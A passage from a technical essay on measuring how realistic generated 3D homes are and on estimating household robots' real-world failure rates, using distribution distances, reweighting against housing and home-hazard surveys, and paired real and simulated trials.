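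Rotating a whole room leaves its features unchanged, which is sensible. But the features also leave out most of what gets a robot stuck. They omit walls, doors, floor area, object sizes and orientations, and anything lying on the floor. The measured distance to real rooms would stay the same even if a dining table blocked the only door or toys covered the carpet.

### Four generators and a control

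The team generated ten bedrooms, ten dining rooms and ten living rooms with each of four systems. In Holodeck, a language model writes spatial rules and a solver places the furniture accordingly. SAGE and SceneWeaver use agents that place objects and revise the result. The real rooms come from Matterport3D and Scan2CAD, which matches the furniture in ScanNet's scans to 3D models.

| | Distance to Matterport3D | Distance to Scan2CAD |
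|---|---|---|
| Holodeck | 0.251 | 0.234 |
| SAGE | 0.219 | 0.225 |
| SceneWeaver | 0.201 | 0.180 |
| SceneBloom | 0.176 | 0.134 |
| Held-out real rooms | −0.001 | 0.014 |

The last row is needed to judge whether 0.176 is large or small. Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025) point out in *PolyGraph Discrepancy* that MMD has no absolute scale, because its value for the same two sets changes with $\sigma$ and the choice of features. They study programs that generate graphs (networks of nodes and links), for which MMD is the standard measure. The SceneBloom team therefore scored ten real rooms from buildings it had set aside against the rest of the collection, as if a generator had made them. The control values are medians over 200 such draws.

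By this standard, SceneBloom is the best of the four systems but still far from real rooms. It closes about 30 percent of the gap between Holodeck's distance and that of real rooms on Matterport3D, and 46 percent on Scan2CAD.

*SceneBloom* does not report the spread of the 200 draws, which would have made the control a proper significance test. If none of the draws scored as high as 0.176, which seems likely given the wide gap, real rooms would reach that distance by chance less than about half a percent of the time. The ranking of the generators is less certain, because SceneBloom is only 0.025 ahead of SceneWeaver on Matterport3D, with ten rooms per type. Krimmel and colleagues found that MMD estimates vary considerably even with 20 to 40 examples.

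SceneBloom also comes first with two other kernels, though the size of its lead depends on the kernel. It is 12 percent closer to Matterport3D than SceneWeaver is with the main kernel, and 58 percent closer with the kernel that KID uses. KID's kernel also reverses the order of SAGE and Holodeck. This dependence on the kernel is a known problem with MMD. *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models* (2021) describes how papers on graph generators chose different kernels and settings, so their scores are not comparable.

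### Which rooms went into the test

The real rooms are not a random sample of homes. The test uses 236 bedrooms, 62 dining rooms and 76 living rooms from Matterport3D, and *Automatic Scene Generation* (2024), a survey, reports that the whole collection covers only 90 buildings. Scan2CAD has more rooms but no room labels, so the SceneBloom team assigned the types from the furniture. A table with chairs suggests a dining room, but the underlying ScanNet scans also include offices, so some of the 495 "dining rooms" may be workplaces. Many of the scans are also repeats of the same rooms.

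The control compares each real collection only with itself. Scoring Matterport3D's rooms against Scan2CAD's would show how far apart two sets of real rooms can be when different people scan and label them. If that distance were 0.1, for example, much of the gap between SceneBloom and real rooms could come from differences in labelling rather than differences in furniture.

All ten generated bedrooms came from the prompt "a bedroom". The real bedrooms presumably include guest rooms and children's rooms, so varying the prompts might produce rooms closer to them. The comparison may also be unfair to Holodeck and SceneWeaver, which ran on the same small language model as SceneBloom, Qwen3-VL-8B. Changing the model changes the rooms, as happened when the SceneSmith team ran HSM and Holodeck on GPT-5.2.

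A more serious worry is that SceneBloom could have copied the rooms it was later compared with, which would make the short distance meaningless. For each prompt, it retrieves up to three floor plans as examples, and some of the plans in its library come from Matterport3D. To prevent copying, the team kept Matterport3D's bedrooms, dining rooms and living rooms out of the library, so every example for these three types comes from 3D-FRONT, a collection of rooms laid out by professional designers. The generated rooms are also nearly as far from the examples they were based on (6.69 in feature space) as from the examples retrieved for other rooms of the same type (6.96), so SceneBloom does not seem to copy its examples closely.

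Without the designers' example rooms, SceneBloom's distance to Matterport3D rose from 0.176 to 0.186, and its distance to Scan2CAD rose from 0.134 to 0.217, which is worse than SceneWeaver's. Much of SceneBloom's realism on Scan2CAD therefore comes from these examples, and a different library of examples would give a different distribution of homes.

### Classifiers and category counts

A classifier can replace the hand-picked features and kernel. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) mix the two sets of examples, train a classifier on part of the mixture to predict which set each example came from, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy on $n$ test examples should be 50 percent, with a standard error of $1/(2\sqrt{n})$. With 200 test rooms, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so an accuracy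 above about 56 percent is evidence of a difference at the usual 5 percent level. The rooms that the classifier labels most confidently also show where the generator goes wrong.

The drawback is that a classifier can use any difference between the two sets of rooms, including ones that don't matter. In *SemLayoutDiff*, Sun, Goel and Chang (2025) tested DiffuScene, an earlier generator, against rooms from 3D-FRONT, which papers in this field often treat as real. They drew the same set of generated bedrooms in several styles. The classifier's accuracy was 58 percent with one drawing program, 72 percent with another, and 87 percent when the second program zoomed in.

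The cause was the choice of furniture models. DiffuScene's rooms reuse a small number of them, which is easier to see in larger pictures. A classifier given only the list of furniture models in each room, without their positions, was right about 99 percent of the time. In a control where both sets of rooms were made by designers, it was right about 50 percent of the time. A test of layouts would have to hide the identity of the furniture models from the classifier.

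Krimmel and colleagues use a classifier's predictions to calculate a distance between two collections, from 0 (no detectable difference) to 1 (perfect separation). Unlike MMD values, these distances can be compared across feature sets. Their method tries several sets of features and keeps the one that separates the collections best. They tested it on graphs and molecules. For homes, it could show whether furniture counts, gap widths or floor clutter best distinguishes generated rooms from real ones.

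The simplest alternative ignores arrangement and compares only how common each kind of object is. With $r_c$ for the share of real objects that belong to category $c$, and $g_c$ for the share of generated ones, Sun and colleagues calculate the category divergence as

$$\sum_c r_c \log\frac{r_c + 10^{-6}}{g_c + 10^{-6}}$$

This measure is very sensitive to missing categories. If a category makes up 1 percent of the objects in the real rooms and the generator never produces it, the omission adds 0.01 × log(10,001) = 0.092 to the total. Producing it at half the real rate adds only 0.007. SemLayoutDiff scores 0.048 overall when given the room's walls, doors and windows, and the two older generators score 0.20 and 0.37. Because the measure pools all rooms, a generator could put every chair in one room and still get a perfect score.

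*RoomTokens* (November 2026) adds a measure that counts pairs of objects by their categories, relative direction and distance, but it still uses 3D-FRONT as the reference. Zhang and colleagues count 6.9 objects per room in their 3D-FRONT rooms, and only 0.2 percent of those objects are small. A generator that matched this reference perfectly would therefore produce almost no clutter.

### ProcTHOR and Infinigen

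Nobody appears to have published an MMD or classifier test of ProcTHOR's or Infinigen's layouts against real ones. For ProcTHOR, the image distances and co-occurrence rankings in the HSSD paper come closest. SceneWeaver makes most of its objects with Infinigen, but an agent directs the arrangement, so its distance is weak evidence about Infinigen's optimizer. *Infinigen Indoors* (2024) reports a preference study in which people compared its rooms with those of ProcTHOR and three other generators, not with real rooms. It warns that lighting and furniture quality may have affected their answers.

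There is indirect evidence on Infinigen. Zhang and colleagues trained the same layout model separately on three sets of rooms, then compared top-down pictures of its output with pictures of Matterport3D's layouts. The model trained on Matterport3D serves as a rough control:

| Training rooms | KID (× 1,000), first model design | Second model design |
|---|---|---|
| Matterport3D | 18 | 13 |
| 3D-FRONT | 22 | 24 |
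| Infinigen | 56 | 65 |

With both designs, the model trained on Infinigen's rooms produced layouts that resembled the scanned ones much less than those from the model trained on designers' rooms. Part of the difference probably comes from small objects, which are common in Infinigen and often unlabelled in scans. The models also add errors of their own.

A direct test would not be hard to run. SceneBloom's features require only the category and position of each piece of furniture, and a generator has this data for everything it places. ProcTHOR-10K already contains 10,000 generated houses, so the number of real rooms available would limit the size of the test.

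### Homes too rare for the test to notice

Even a distance close to zero would not rule out a large error in the failure rate. Suppose that the real population consists of a share $1-\varepsilon$ of homes exactly like the generator's and a share $\varepsilon$ of other homes, with distribution $o$, that it never produces. Then

$$\text{MMD}^2(r,g) = \varepsilon^2\,\text{MMD}^2(o,g) \le 2\varepsilon^2$$

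The limit is 2 because each of the two average similarities within a set is at most 1. With 5 percent of homes missing, the squared MMD is at most 0.005, which is less than the 0.014 that real rooms score against Scan2CAD. In the earlier ProcTHOR example, the missing 5 percent of homes accounted for about three quarters of a policy's failures.

A classifier would also struggle, because even the best possible one could only recognise the missing kind of home as real and guess about the rest, giving an accuracy of 52.5 percent. By the power formula in Lopez-Paz and Oquab, an 80 percent chance of detecting this would require about 2,500 test homes, half of them real, in addition to those used for training. Describing each home in more detail would not easily solve this, because *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) shows that kernel tests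 lose power as the number of features grows.

The search for a particular feature, such as a stairlift or a doorway half blocked by a wardrobe, has a similar limit. If a share $p$ of all homes has the feature, a random sample of $n$ homes will miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-np}$, which drops to 5 percent when $np$ is about 3. This result is called the rule of three. If a feature is absent from the $n$ sampled homes, it may still occur in up to $3/n$ of all homes, with 95 percent confidence.

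SceneBloom tests its robot policies in the 36 validation homes of HM3D. A feature that appears in none of them could still occur in up to 3/36, or about 8 percent, of homes. If the feature were absent from all 1,000 buildings in HM3D, the limit would be 0.3 percent. A policy that always failed in that 0.3 percent of homes would have 30 additional failures per 10,000 rollouts.

The rule also assumes a random sample, which HM3D is not. Its creators rejected scans with many closed doors, for example, so closed doors could be far more common in real homes than any calculation from $n$ = 1,000 would suggest.

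### What furniture positions do to a navigation policy

The SceneBloom team also trained robots in its rooms, again on ObjectNav, which gives some evidence about which features of a layout matter. The team joined generated rooms into houses along a corridor. They then took a policy that maps what it has seen and learns where to search next, and trained copies of it on these houses, on real HM3D scans, and on two altered versions of the houses. In one version, they moved the floor furniture to random positions within each room. In the other, a language model generated the positions.

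| Success in 36 real homes after training in | 40 houses | 80 houses | 120 houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans | 33.7% | 32.5% | 32.9% |
| SceneBloom houses, furniture shuffled | 32.5% | 32.7% | 33.5% |
| SceneBloom houses, positions from a language model | 34.0% | 34.1% | 34.4% |
| SceneBloom houses | 34.7% | 35.6% | 35.6% |

An untrained copy succeeded in 29.7 percent of episodes. The shuffled houses contain the same furniture as the originals, so the difference of about 2.4 points between them is the effect of arrangement. This difference is small but appears at all three sizes. Each figure is the average of three training runs, tested on the same 1,000 episodes.

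The team traced part of the effect to blocked floors. After shuffling, 37 percent of the single-room versions had floors split into areas that a robot 34 centimetres wide could not move between, compared with 1 percent of the originals. Training searches in the split rooms were shorter because the robot and its target had to be in the same area.

Furniture that cuts the floor in two is also likely to affect a robot's failure rate, but the measure of distance between generated and real rooms does not include it. *SceneBloom* treats fewer split floors as better, which makes sense for training. To estimate an absolute failure rate, however, generated rooms should have split floors as often as real homes do, and *SceneBloom* compares split floors only among generated rooms.

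A second experiment changed how well the target was hidden. The team added a row of tall wardrobes to each generated room, then measured in how many episodes the robot could not see its target:

| | Hidden at the start | Still hidden after a full turn |
|---|---|---|
| SceneBloom rooms | 50.1% | 0.8% |
| With wardrobes | 68.2% | 16.4% |
| With wardrobes, other furniture shuffled | 81.5% | 18.4% |
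| Real homes | 87.7% | 58.9% |

The robot can almost always find the target by turning on the spot in the original rooms, but in real homes it has to move around to find it in most episodes. SceneBloom has the most realistic layouts of the four generators by MMD, but a search test in its single rooms would still be far too easy.

Training in rooms with wardrobes helped a little. The team fine-tuned an existing policy in the generated rooms and tested it in 864 episodes in real homes. Its success rate was 48.3 percent before fine-tuning, 48.6 percent after training in the original rooms, and 49.5 percent after training in rooms with wardrobes. When the team shuffled the rest of the furniture around the same wardrobes, the rate was 48.3 percent. The largest gain was about 11 episodes, which could be chance. It grew to 2 points when the team dropped the 233 episodes with doubtful labels.

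None of this validates a failure rate measured in SceneBloom's rooms. In the first experiment, training in the generated houses produced a better policy than training in real scans from the same collection as the test homes. Training benefit therefore doesn't measure realism, since the scans were of real homes. A more likely explanation is that the generated houses were easier to learn from. The policy ended 92 percent of its training searches there by stopping on its own, compared with 75 percent in the scans, where it more often ran out of time.

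Before fine-tuning, the existing policy failed in 47 percent of episodes in generated rooms and 52 percent in real homes. Both rates are for searches for kinds of object outside the fine-tuning set. They are surprisingly close, given how much easier the search is in the generated rooms. The policy was trained in HM3D scans, so the unfamiliar look of the generated rooms may have raised its failure rate about as much as the easier search lowered it. A policy trained on generated images would be less affected by the rooms' look, and could fail much less often there than in real homes.

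## Reweighting generated homes with housing surveys and home inspections

A tester who wants the population failure rate can keep the generator and weight its homes to match measurements of real housing, such as how many rooms homes have or how often objects are in the way. Survey statisticians call this post-stratification. How much it can help depends on how far apart $P_G$ and $P_H$ can be before weighting.

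### How wrong the unweighted rate can be

The total variation distance between the generator's distribution $g$ and the population's distribution $r$ is

$$\text{TV}(g,r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |g(h) - r(h)|$$

It is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, so it is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no home in common. Since $f(h)$ lies between 0 and 1,

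$$|P_G - P_H| \le \text{TV}(g,r)$$

The gap reaches this limit if the policy always fails in the homes that are more common in the population than in the generator, and never fails in any others. The extra probability of those homes in the population adds up to the total variation distance.

A distance of 0.01 would be an exceptionally good result for a generator. If the policy fails in 30 percent of generated homes, $P_H$ is between 29 and 31 percent, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But if the policy fails once in 10,000 rollouts, $P_H$ could be anything from zero to 101 in 10,000. The distance would have to be 0.0001 or less to guarantee that the real rate is no more than double this measured rate.

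Nobody could confirm a distance that small. At a distance of 0.01, even the best possible classifier would be right only 50.5 percent of the time when shown equal numbers of generated and real homes. Distinguishing that accuracy from guessing would take about 62,000 test homes, by the power calculation used earlier for two-sample tests.

The bound is pessimistic because it allows for a policy that always fails in some homes. But even if a tester knew that the policy fails in at most 5 percent of rollouts in every home, the bound on the gap would be 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, which is five times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. To get a useful answer, the tester needs to know which kinds of home cause the failures and how common those homes are.

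### Weighting one kind of home at a time

Suppose the tester sorts all homes into groups, or strata, using something measurable in both generated and real homes. Let $g_k$ be the generator's share of homes in stratum $k$, $r_k$ the population's share, and $f_k$ the failure rate there. If $f_k$ is the same for generated and real homes,

$$P_H = \sum_k r_k f_k$$

Giving every generated home in stratum $k$ a weight of $r_k/g_k$ produces the same result. In this invented example, the strata are levels of clutter:

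| Homes | Failure rate | Generator's share | Contribution to $P_G$ | Real share | Contribution to $P_H$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 0.0001 | 80% | 0.00008 | 60% | 0.00006 | 0.75 |
| Medium | 0.001 | 19% | 0.00019 | 30% | 0.00030 | 1.58 |
| Cluttered | 0.01 | 1% | 0.00010 | 10% | 0.00100 | 10 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.00037 | 100% | 0.00136 | |

The population failure rate is 3.7 times the generator's. Cluttered homes cause about a quarter of the failures in the generator's mix of homes and about three quarters in the real mix. The total variation distance between the two sets of shares is 0.20, so the general bound alone would have allowed a failure rate of up to 20 percent. Knowing the failure rate in each stratum makes it possible to calculate a single figure instead.

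Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each rollout. For $N$ rollouts spread across the generator's mix, it is

$$\frac{N}{0.60^2/0.80 + 0.30^2/0.19 + 0.10^2/0.01} = \frac{N}{1.92} \approx 0.52\,N$$

By this formula, 100,000 weighted rollouts are equivalent to about 52,000 drawn from the real mix, which is a large overestimate here because the formula ignores where the failures happen. The generator supplies only 1,000 cluttered homes, in which the tester can expect about ten failures, each with a weight of 10. The weighted estimate has a standard error of about 0.00032, about the same as 13,000 rollouts from the real mix would give.

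The tester can get a much smaller standard error by choosing how many homes of each kind to test. The most precise split, Neyman allocation, makes the number of rollouts in each stratum proportional to $r_k\sqrt{f_k(1-f_k)}$. In the example, the split is 24 percent tidy homes, 37 percent medium and 39 percent cluttered, and the standard error falls to 0.00008. The tester would need a pilot run first to estimate the failure rates in the formula.

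Finding enough cluttered homes could be the hard part. If only one in a hundred generated homes is cluttered, getting 39,000 cluttered homes means generating 3.9 million. This would take 16 days at the speed of ProcTHOR's workstation, or cost tens of millions of dollars at SceneSmith's prices. Running several rollouts in each cluttered home would reduce the number of homes needed, but each rollout would give less information than one in a separate home.

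The real shares are uncertain too. If the 10 percent figure comes from inspecting 100 randomly chosen homes, its standard error is 3 percentage points, and an error of that size shifts the estimate of $P_H$ by about 0.0003. Reducing this error requires inspecting more homes rather than running more rollouts.

### Homes with nothing to reweight

Suppose that 2 percent of real homes have a feature the generator never makes, such as a stairlift rail along the floor, and that the policy fails in 5 percent of rollouts in those homes. They add 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 to the population failure rate. The other 98 percent add 0.98 × 0.00136 = 0.00133, so the total is about 0.0023.

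Reweighting cannot recover the missing 0.001, just as it cannot account for the blocked rooms that ProcTHOR never makes. The generated homes include none with stairlifts, so $g_k = 0$ and the weight would be 0.02 divided by zero. Spreading the missing 2 percent across the other strata assumes that stairlift homes are as safe as the rest, and leaves the estimate near 0.00136.

A tester who knows the missing share can at least bound its effect on $P_H$. If 2 percent is missing and the failure rate there is unknown, $P_H$ lies between 0.0013 and 0.0213, which is too wide a range to be much use. A few dozen real trials in homes with the feature, or a hand-built simulation of it, would narrow the range far more than another million rollouts in generated homes.

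### Rooms, storeys and ceilings

National housing surveys can supply some of the real shares. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) surveys households about their energy use and also collects data on the buildings. EIA's *Structural and geographic characteristics of U.S. homes, by home size, 2024* (2026) gives preliminary figures for 132.5 million homes. It covers only occupied main residences and excludes second homes, military housing and group quarters.

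The SPOC team's layout frequencies allow a rough comparison with ProcTHOR. EIA leaves bathrooms out of its room counts, so the table counts SPOC's houses in the same way:

| Rooms, without bathrooms | US homes | SPOC's ProcTHOR houses | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or fewer | 4.7% | 25% | 0.19 |
| Three to five | 35.2% | about 50% | 0.70 |
| Six or more | 60.2% | at most 25% | at least 2.4 |

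Compared with homes in the United States, SPOC's mix has about five times the share of very small homes and less than half the share of large ones. If all of SPOC's seven- and eight-room houses count as large, weighting its homes to match the survey reduces the effective sample size to 59 percent of the actual one. A policy that failed in 10 percent of rollouts in very small homes, 30 percent in medium ones and 60 percent in large ones would have an overall failure rate of 32.5 percent in SPOC's mix and 47 percent in the American mix.

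EIA's *Average square footage of U.S. homes, 2024* (2026) gives an average of 1,845 square feet (171 square metres), compared with 96 square metres in ProcTHOR-10K. Floor area is harder to compare because EIA's figure includes basements and some attics and garages, where a household robot may never go.

Comparing homes with the same rooms is fairer. A ProcTHOR house with a bedroom, a bathroom, a kitchen and a living room has three rooms by EIA's count, which excludes bathrooms. In the survey, 79 percent of three-room homes have less than 1,000 square feet (93 square metres). Under ProcTHOR's default settings, a little under half of these houses would be that small. But most real three-room homes are flats. EIA's *Average square footage of single-family homes, 2024* (2026) gives an average of 1,225 square feet (114 square metres) for three-room single-family houses, slightly more than a typical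 ProcTHOR house with three rooms. ProcTHOR's stretched floor plans are therefore too large for many small flats but not for small houses, so the right weights depend on whether the customers live in flats or houses.

The survey also includes kinds of homes that weighting can't represent, because the generated set has none. About 51 percent of American homes have no ceiling higher than eight feet, and ProcTHOR's lowest ceiling is slightly above that. At least 31 percent have more than one storey or a split level, and ProcTHOR-10K has no such homes. The true share is probably higher, because EIA did not ask about storeys in flats and mobile homes. The missing ceiling heights may hardly affect a floor-cleaning robot, but stairs could cause most of its serious failures.

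Sampling error is not the main concern for features like these. EIA's standard error for the number of three-room homes is 2.4 percent of the estimate, or about 0.2 percentage points of all homes. Estimates for rare combinations of features are much less certain, and EIA withholds any figure based on fewer than ten households.

A bigger difficulty is that published totals for individual features don't show how often those features occur together. Three-room homes make up 7.4 percent of homes, and homes under 1,000 square feet make up 24.2 percent. If the two features were unrelated, 1.8 percent of homes would have both, but the survey figure is 5.9 percent.

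The overall failure rate can depend on how often features of a home occur together. Suppose half of all homes are small, half are cluttered, and a policy fails in 4 percent of rollouts in homes that are both and never in other homes. If clutter is unrelated to size, a quarter of homes are both and the overall failure rate is 1 percent. If every cluttered home is small, half of homes are both and the rate is 2 percent. Raking, a common reweighting method, adjusts the weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats until all of them match. In this example it would match the totals for size and clutter, but the relation between the two would come largely from the generator.

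Records for individual households avoid some of this problem. The American Housing Survey publishes responses household by household. The US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) describes it as the country's largest regular national housing sample survey. According to a guide from Morgan State University, it covers storeys, rooms, bedrooms, bathrooms and floor area. A tester could directly count how many surveyed homes have each combination of these features.

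Neither survey records how the rooms connect or where the doors are. Collections of real floor plans do, including Swiss Dwellings, the source of HomeLoop's apartments. A tester would need the whole collection with its own weights, since HomeLoop selected its plans for variety. All of these sources also count each home once. If a robot does ten jobs a day in one home and one a week in another, $P_H$ should give the first home 70 times the weight of the second.

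### Loose rugs and blocked paths

The best population data on floor hazards comes from research on falls among older people. Some hazards that trip people, such as loose rugs and cables across doorways, can also stop a robot. People over 65 may also be among the main customers for household robots, though data from their homes is little help in estimating how many toys lie on the floor in a family's home.

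*Falls associated with indoor and outdoor environmental hazards among community-dwelling older adults* (Lee, 2021) used a national US survey of people aged 65 and over. Interviewers visited the homes of 6,680 people in 2011 and noted whether they saw broken furniture or lamps, flooring in need of repair, or other tripping hazards such as blocked pathways, unsecured rugs or cords in the path. They saw at least one of these three indoor hazards for 13.7 percent of the people with usable records.

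*A population-based study of environmental hazards in the homes of older persons* (Gill, Williams and colleagues, 1999) assessed the homes of 1,000 people aged 72 and over. It found at least two hazards in nearly every home, in 59 percent of bathrooms, and in 23 to 42 percent of other rooms, depending on the room type.

The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the researchers counted different things. Researchers find more hazards with a thorough checklist than with three yes-or-no questions, and some checklist items, like a missing grab bar by the bath, are irrelevant to a robot. But a tester who defined "hazardous homes" as a stratum could set its share at 14 percent or at nearly 100 percent, depending on which study they used. The weights are meaningful only if the tester sorts the generated homes by the same definition as the real ones.

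Lee's three items are also too coarse. A broken lamp counts the same as a cord across the hall, and one loose rug puts a home in the same group as a blocked corridor. *OLDER ADULT FALLS IN THE COMMUNITY* (Das Gupta, Kelekar and Turner, 2023) reports that the 2018–2019 rounds of the same national survey also record room clutter. The paper combines clutter with peeling paint, pests and other problems into a measure of home disorder. Robot testing would need the separate survey items.

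The way a study selects homes also affects its estimate of how common hazards are. *Home environmental hazards and the risk of fall injury events* (1998) compares 270 older people in South Miami Beach who had been hurt in falls at home with 691 others, matched by age and sex and chosen at random from Medicare files. If dangerous homes cause more falls, pooling all 961 homes would overstate how common hazards are. The 691 comparison homes would give a better estimate, but only for South Miami Beach and for the ages and sexes of the injured group.

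### Can inspectors agree on clutter?

HEAVI, a home inspection scale for visually impaired people, is closer to what a robot tester needs. It defines clutter as items other than furniture that cover walkable floor space. Inspectors rate the share of that space covered as none, 1–25, 26–50, 51–75 or 76–100 percent. A program could calculate the same share for a generated home from its list of objects.

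In *Evaluation of the Home Environment Assessment for the Visually Impaired (HEAVI)*, Swenor, Yonge and colleagues (2016) sent an occupational therapist and two less experienced raters through 20 homes in the Baltimore and Washington area. They asked residents not to tidy up first. They measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

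| Hazard | Agreement among the three raters |
|---|---|
| Hallway narrower than 36 inches | 0.79 |
| Doorway too narrow or too wide | 0.78 |
| Unsecured rugs or curling edges | 0.68 |
| More than half the floor covered | 0.60 |
| Objects in a pathway | 0.40 |
| Loose cords on the floor | 0.28 |
| Walkway narrowed by furniture or obstacles | 0.15 |
| Blankets or sheets on the floor | 0.09 |

The raters agreed well about widths they could measure with a tape but poorly about cords and narrowed walkways, which are among the things most likely to stop a robot. With only 20 homes, all the agreement figures are uncertain, but the lowest are too low to use for weighting. Swenor and colleagues dropped the last four items from the final version of HEAVI. The threshold of half the floor is unsuitable for robot testing, since one cable can stop a robot on an otherwise empty floor.

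Rating errors can distort the failure rate considerably. Suppose 10 percent of homes are cluttered, and inspectors recognise 80 percent of those but also mark 10 percent of the other homes as cluttered. They will report 17 percent of homes as cluttered, 8 percent correctly and 9 percent wrongly. In the three-stratum example, if the remaining 83 percent are divided between tidy and medium homes in the same ratio as before, the estimated failure rate rises from 0.00136 to 0.0020, which is about 50 percent too high.

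Surveying customers would be cheaper than inspecting their homes, but less reliable. In *A self assessment tool was reliable in identifying hazards*, 52 women aged 67 to 97 checked their own homes, and trained observers checked the same homes separately. The women and the observers agreed well on most items, but the observers were significantly more likely to report tripping hazards, particularly objects in walkways. This may be because people stop noticing objects they step around every day. It might be better for the robot to measure the width of every gap with its own sensors, and then to measure gaps in generated homes by the same rule.

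### Counting possessions

Inventories of household objects are more detailed but cover few homes. The University of California's *Book documents cluttered paradise of middle class* describes a study by UCLA archaeologists and anthropologists of 32 middle-class Los Angeles families with two working parents. The first household had 2,260 visible possessions in two bedrooms and a living room, according to a passage from the study in *A Culture of Clutter*.

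That is about 750 objects per room, compared with 71 in SceneSmith's rooms and about 40 in the lived-in homes that Xu and colleagues copied. The family may have been unusual, since its rooms were the first the researchers coded rather than a random sample. But much of the gap probably comes from the counting rule, since a shelf with 200 books can count as 200 objects or as one. The study's lead author, the archaeologist Jeanne Arnold, called the work incredibly labour-intensive and said it might never be repeated, so inventories like this are unlikely to provide national shares.

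For some tasks, a narrower count would be more useful. Xu and colleagues report an average of 9.0 objects with moving parts per living room and 7.7 per kitchen. Someone testing a robot that opens cupboards could weight generated kitchens by how many such objects they contain, though a sample of 30 homes shows only roughly how that number varies.

The requests people make also need weights, as the 18 kinds of object in the MolmoSpaces pick test showed. *A List of Household Objects for Robotic Retrieval* (2009) describes an attempt to find out which objects people with ALS, a disease that gradually takes away movement, need fetched. Eight patients and their caregivers spent a week recording when objects were dropped or out of reach, and 15 patients then rated how important it was for a robot to fetch each kind. The ratings can't be used directly as shares of requests because they combine how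 often a person needs an object with how much it matters, but a longer diary kept by more people could provide those shares.

### When homes in the same stratum differ

Weighting assumes that a policy fails equally often in generated and real homes of the same stratum. If the failure rates are $f_k^G$ and $f_k^H$, the remaining error is

$$\sum_k r_k\,(f_k^G - f_k^H)$$

In the invented example, suppose the generator puts all clutter on tables, while real cluttered homes also have it on the floor. The policy fails in 1 percent of rollouts in the generated cluttered homes but 3 percent in the real ones. This adds 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.002 to the population failure rate, which becomes 0.0034 instead of the estimated 0.0014. The estimate is too low by more than half, even though the shares are all correct. ProcTHOR could produce this error because it never scatters small objects on the floor.

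Size and clutter are sensible choices for strata because both affect how robots perform. *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that one policy reached its goal in 70.9 percent of rollouts in a small G-shaped layout and 47.5 percent in a large one. Every failure in the main evaluation was a timeout, so a longer time limit might shrink the difference. In *Distracted Robot* (2025), a real robot arm worked among 0 to 16 distracting objects, and its success rate tended to fall as their number rose. Clutter had a larger effect on more complex tasks, so strata chosen for one task may be too coarse for another.

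Weighting by size and clutter still leaves out many features of a home that can affect failure rates, such as lighting. ElMallah and colleagues tested a robot controlled by the AI model Gemma in other simulated homes. It passed 8 of 15 tasks in a home of 125 square metres and 4 of 17 in one of 144. With so few tasks, chance could explain the difference. But in the second home and one other, the office was so dark that the vision software discarded a mug the robot was looking for, and no housing survey records how dark people keep their offices.

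Adding more features makes the homes in each stratum more alike but leaves fewer homes in each. Ten features with three levels each give 59,049 strata, most of which would contain no inspected home. A tester therefore has to choose a few features, ideally ones that predict failure, and the rollouts can help identify them. If failures in generated homes depend strongly on the narrowest gap along the route, the next inspection should measure gaps, even if that means not counting windows.

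### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

Weights change the mix of homes but leave the simulator's errors in place. The paired real and simulated trials mentioned in the first section can correct those. With $n$ real homes and their simulated copies, $N$ further simulations, $y = 1$ for a real failure and $s = 1$ for a simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - s_i)$$

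The first term is the failure rate in the large simulated sample. The second, called the rectifier, is the simulator's average error.

Suppose the policy fails in 5 percent of a very large number of simulated rollouts. In 100 paired trials, it fails 12 times in reality and 6 times in simulation. The rectifier is therefore +6 percentage points, and the corrected failure rate is 11 percent. If the policy failed in both versions of the home in five of the pairs, the standard error is about 2.8 points. The 100 real trials alone would give a failure rate of 12 percent with a standard error of 3.2 points. Using the simulator reduces the number of real trials needed for the same precision by about 28 percent.

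The savings in published experiments are similar. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* calls its version of this method SureSim and tests it on a robot arm that picks up objects, mostly toy kitchen items. With 60 paired trials, SureSim saved over 25 percent of the real trials for one policy, whose real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and over 20 percent for another, with a correlation of 0.59.

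When the team left out a difficult starting position, the second policy's correlation dropped to about −0.05 and the simulator provided no benefit. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands and how researchers test them, states that adding simulation helps only if the rectifier varies less than the real results do.

More simulation cannot make up for too few real trials. SureSim increased the number of simulated trials to 50,000 by reusing objects, but the interval stopped shrinking well before that because the 60 pairs limited how narrow it could get.

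*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Chen, Mahboob and Weng, 2026) improves the statistics by treating estimation as a series of bets. In methods of this kind, a tester takes a candidate failure rate, starts with one unit of imaginary money, and bets on each real trial at odds that would be fair if the candidate were correct. If the money ever grows to 20 units, the tester can reject that rate with 95 percent confidence. The rates that are not rejected form the confidence interval. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (Chen and Weng, 2026) brings simulators into a version that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. This suits trials in people's homes, because the team can stop as soon as the estimate is precise enough. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) is a follow-up.

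With any of these methods, the tester must still choose the population. SureSim's guarantee assumes that all the test environments are independent draws from the distribution of interest, and that the tester picks the ones for real trials at random. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) uses the paired method for a benchmark of delicate manipulation and relies on the same assumptions. For $P_H$, the real trials must therefore take place in a random sample of the homes where customers will use the robot, with each home's chance of selection proportional to its share of use. Trials in employees' flats would correct the simulator for those flats rather than for customers' homes.

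The extra simulated rollouts have to come from the same population, and this is easy to overlook. In SureSim they are meant to be copies of real environments too, although the team had to approximate this with objects from a public library. If a tester uses generated homes instead, the expected result is

$$P_H + (S_G - S_H)$$

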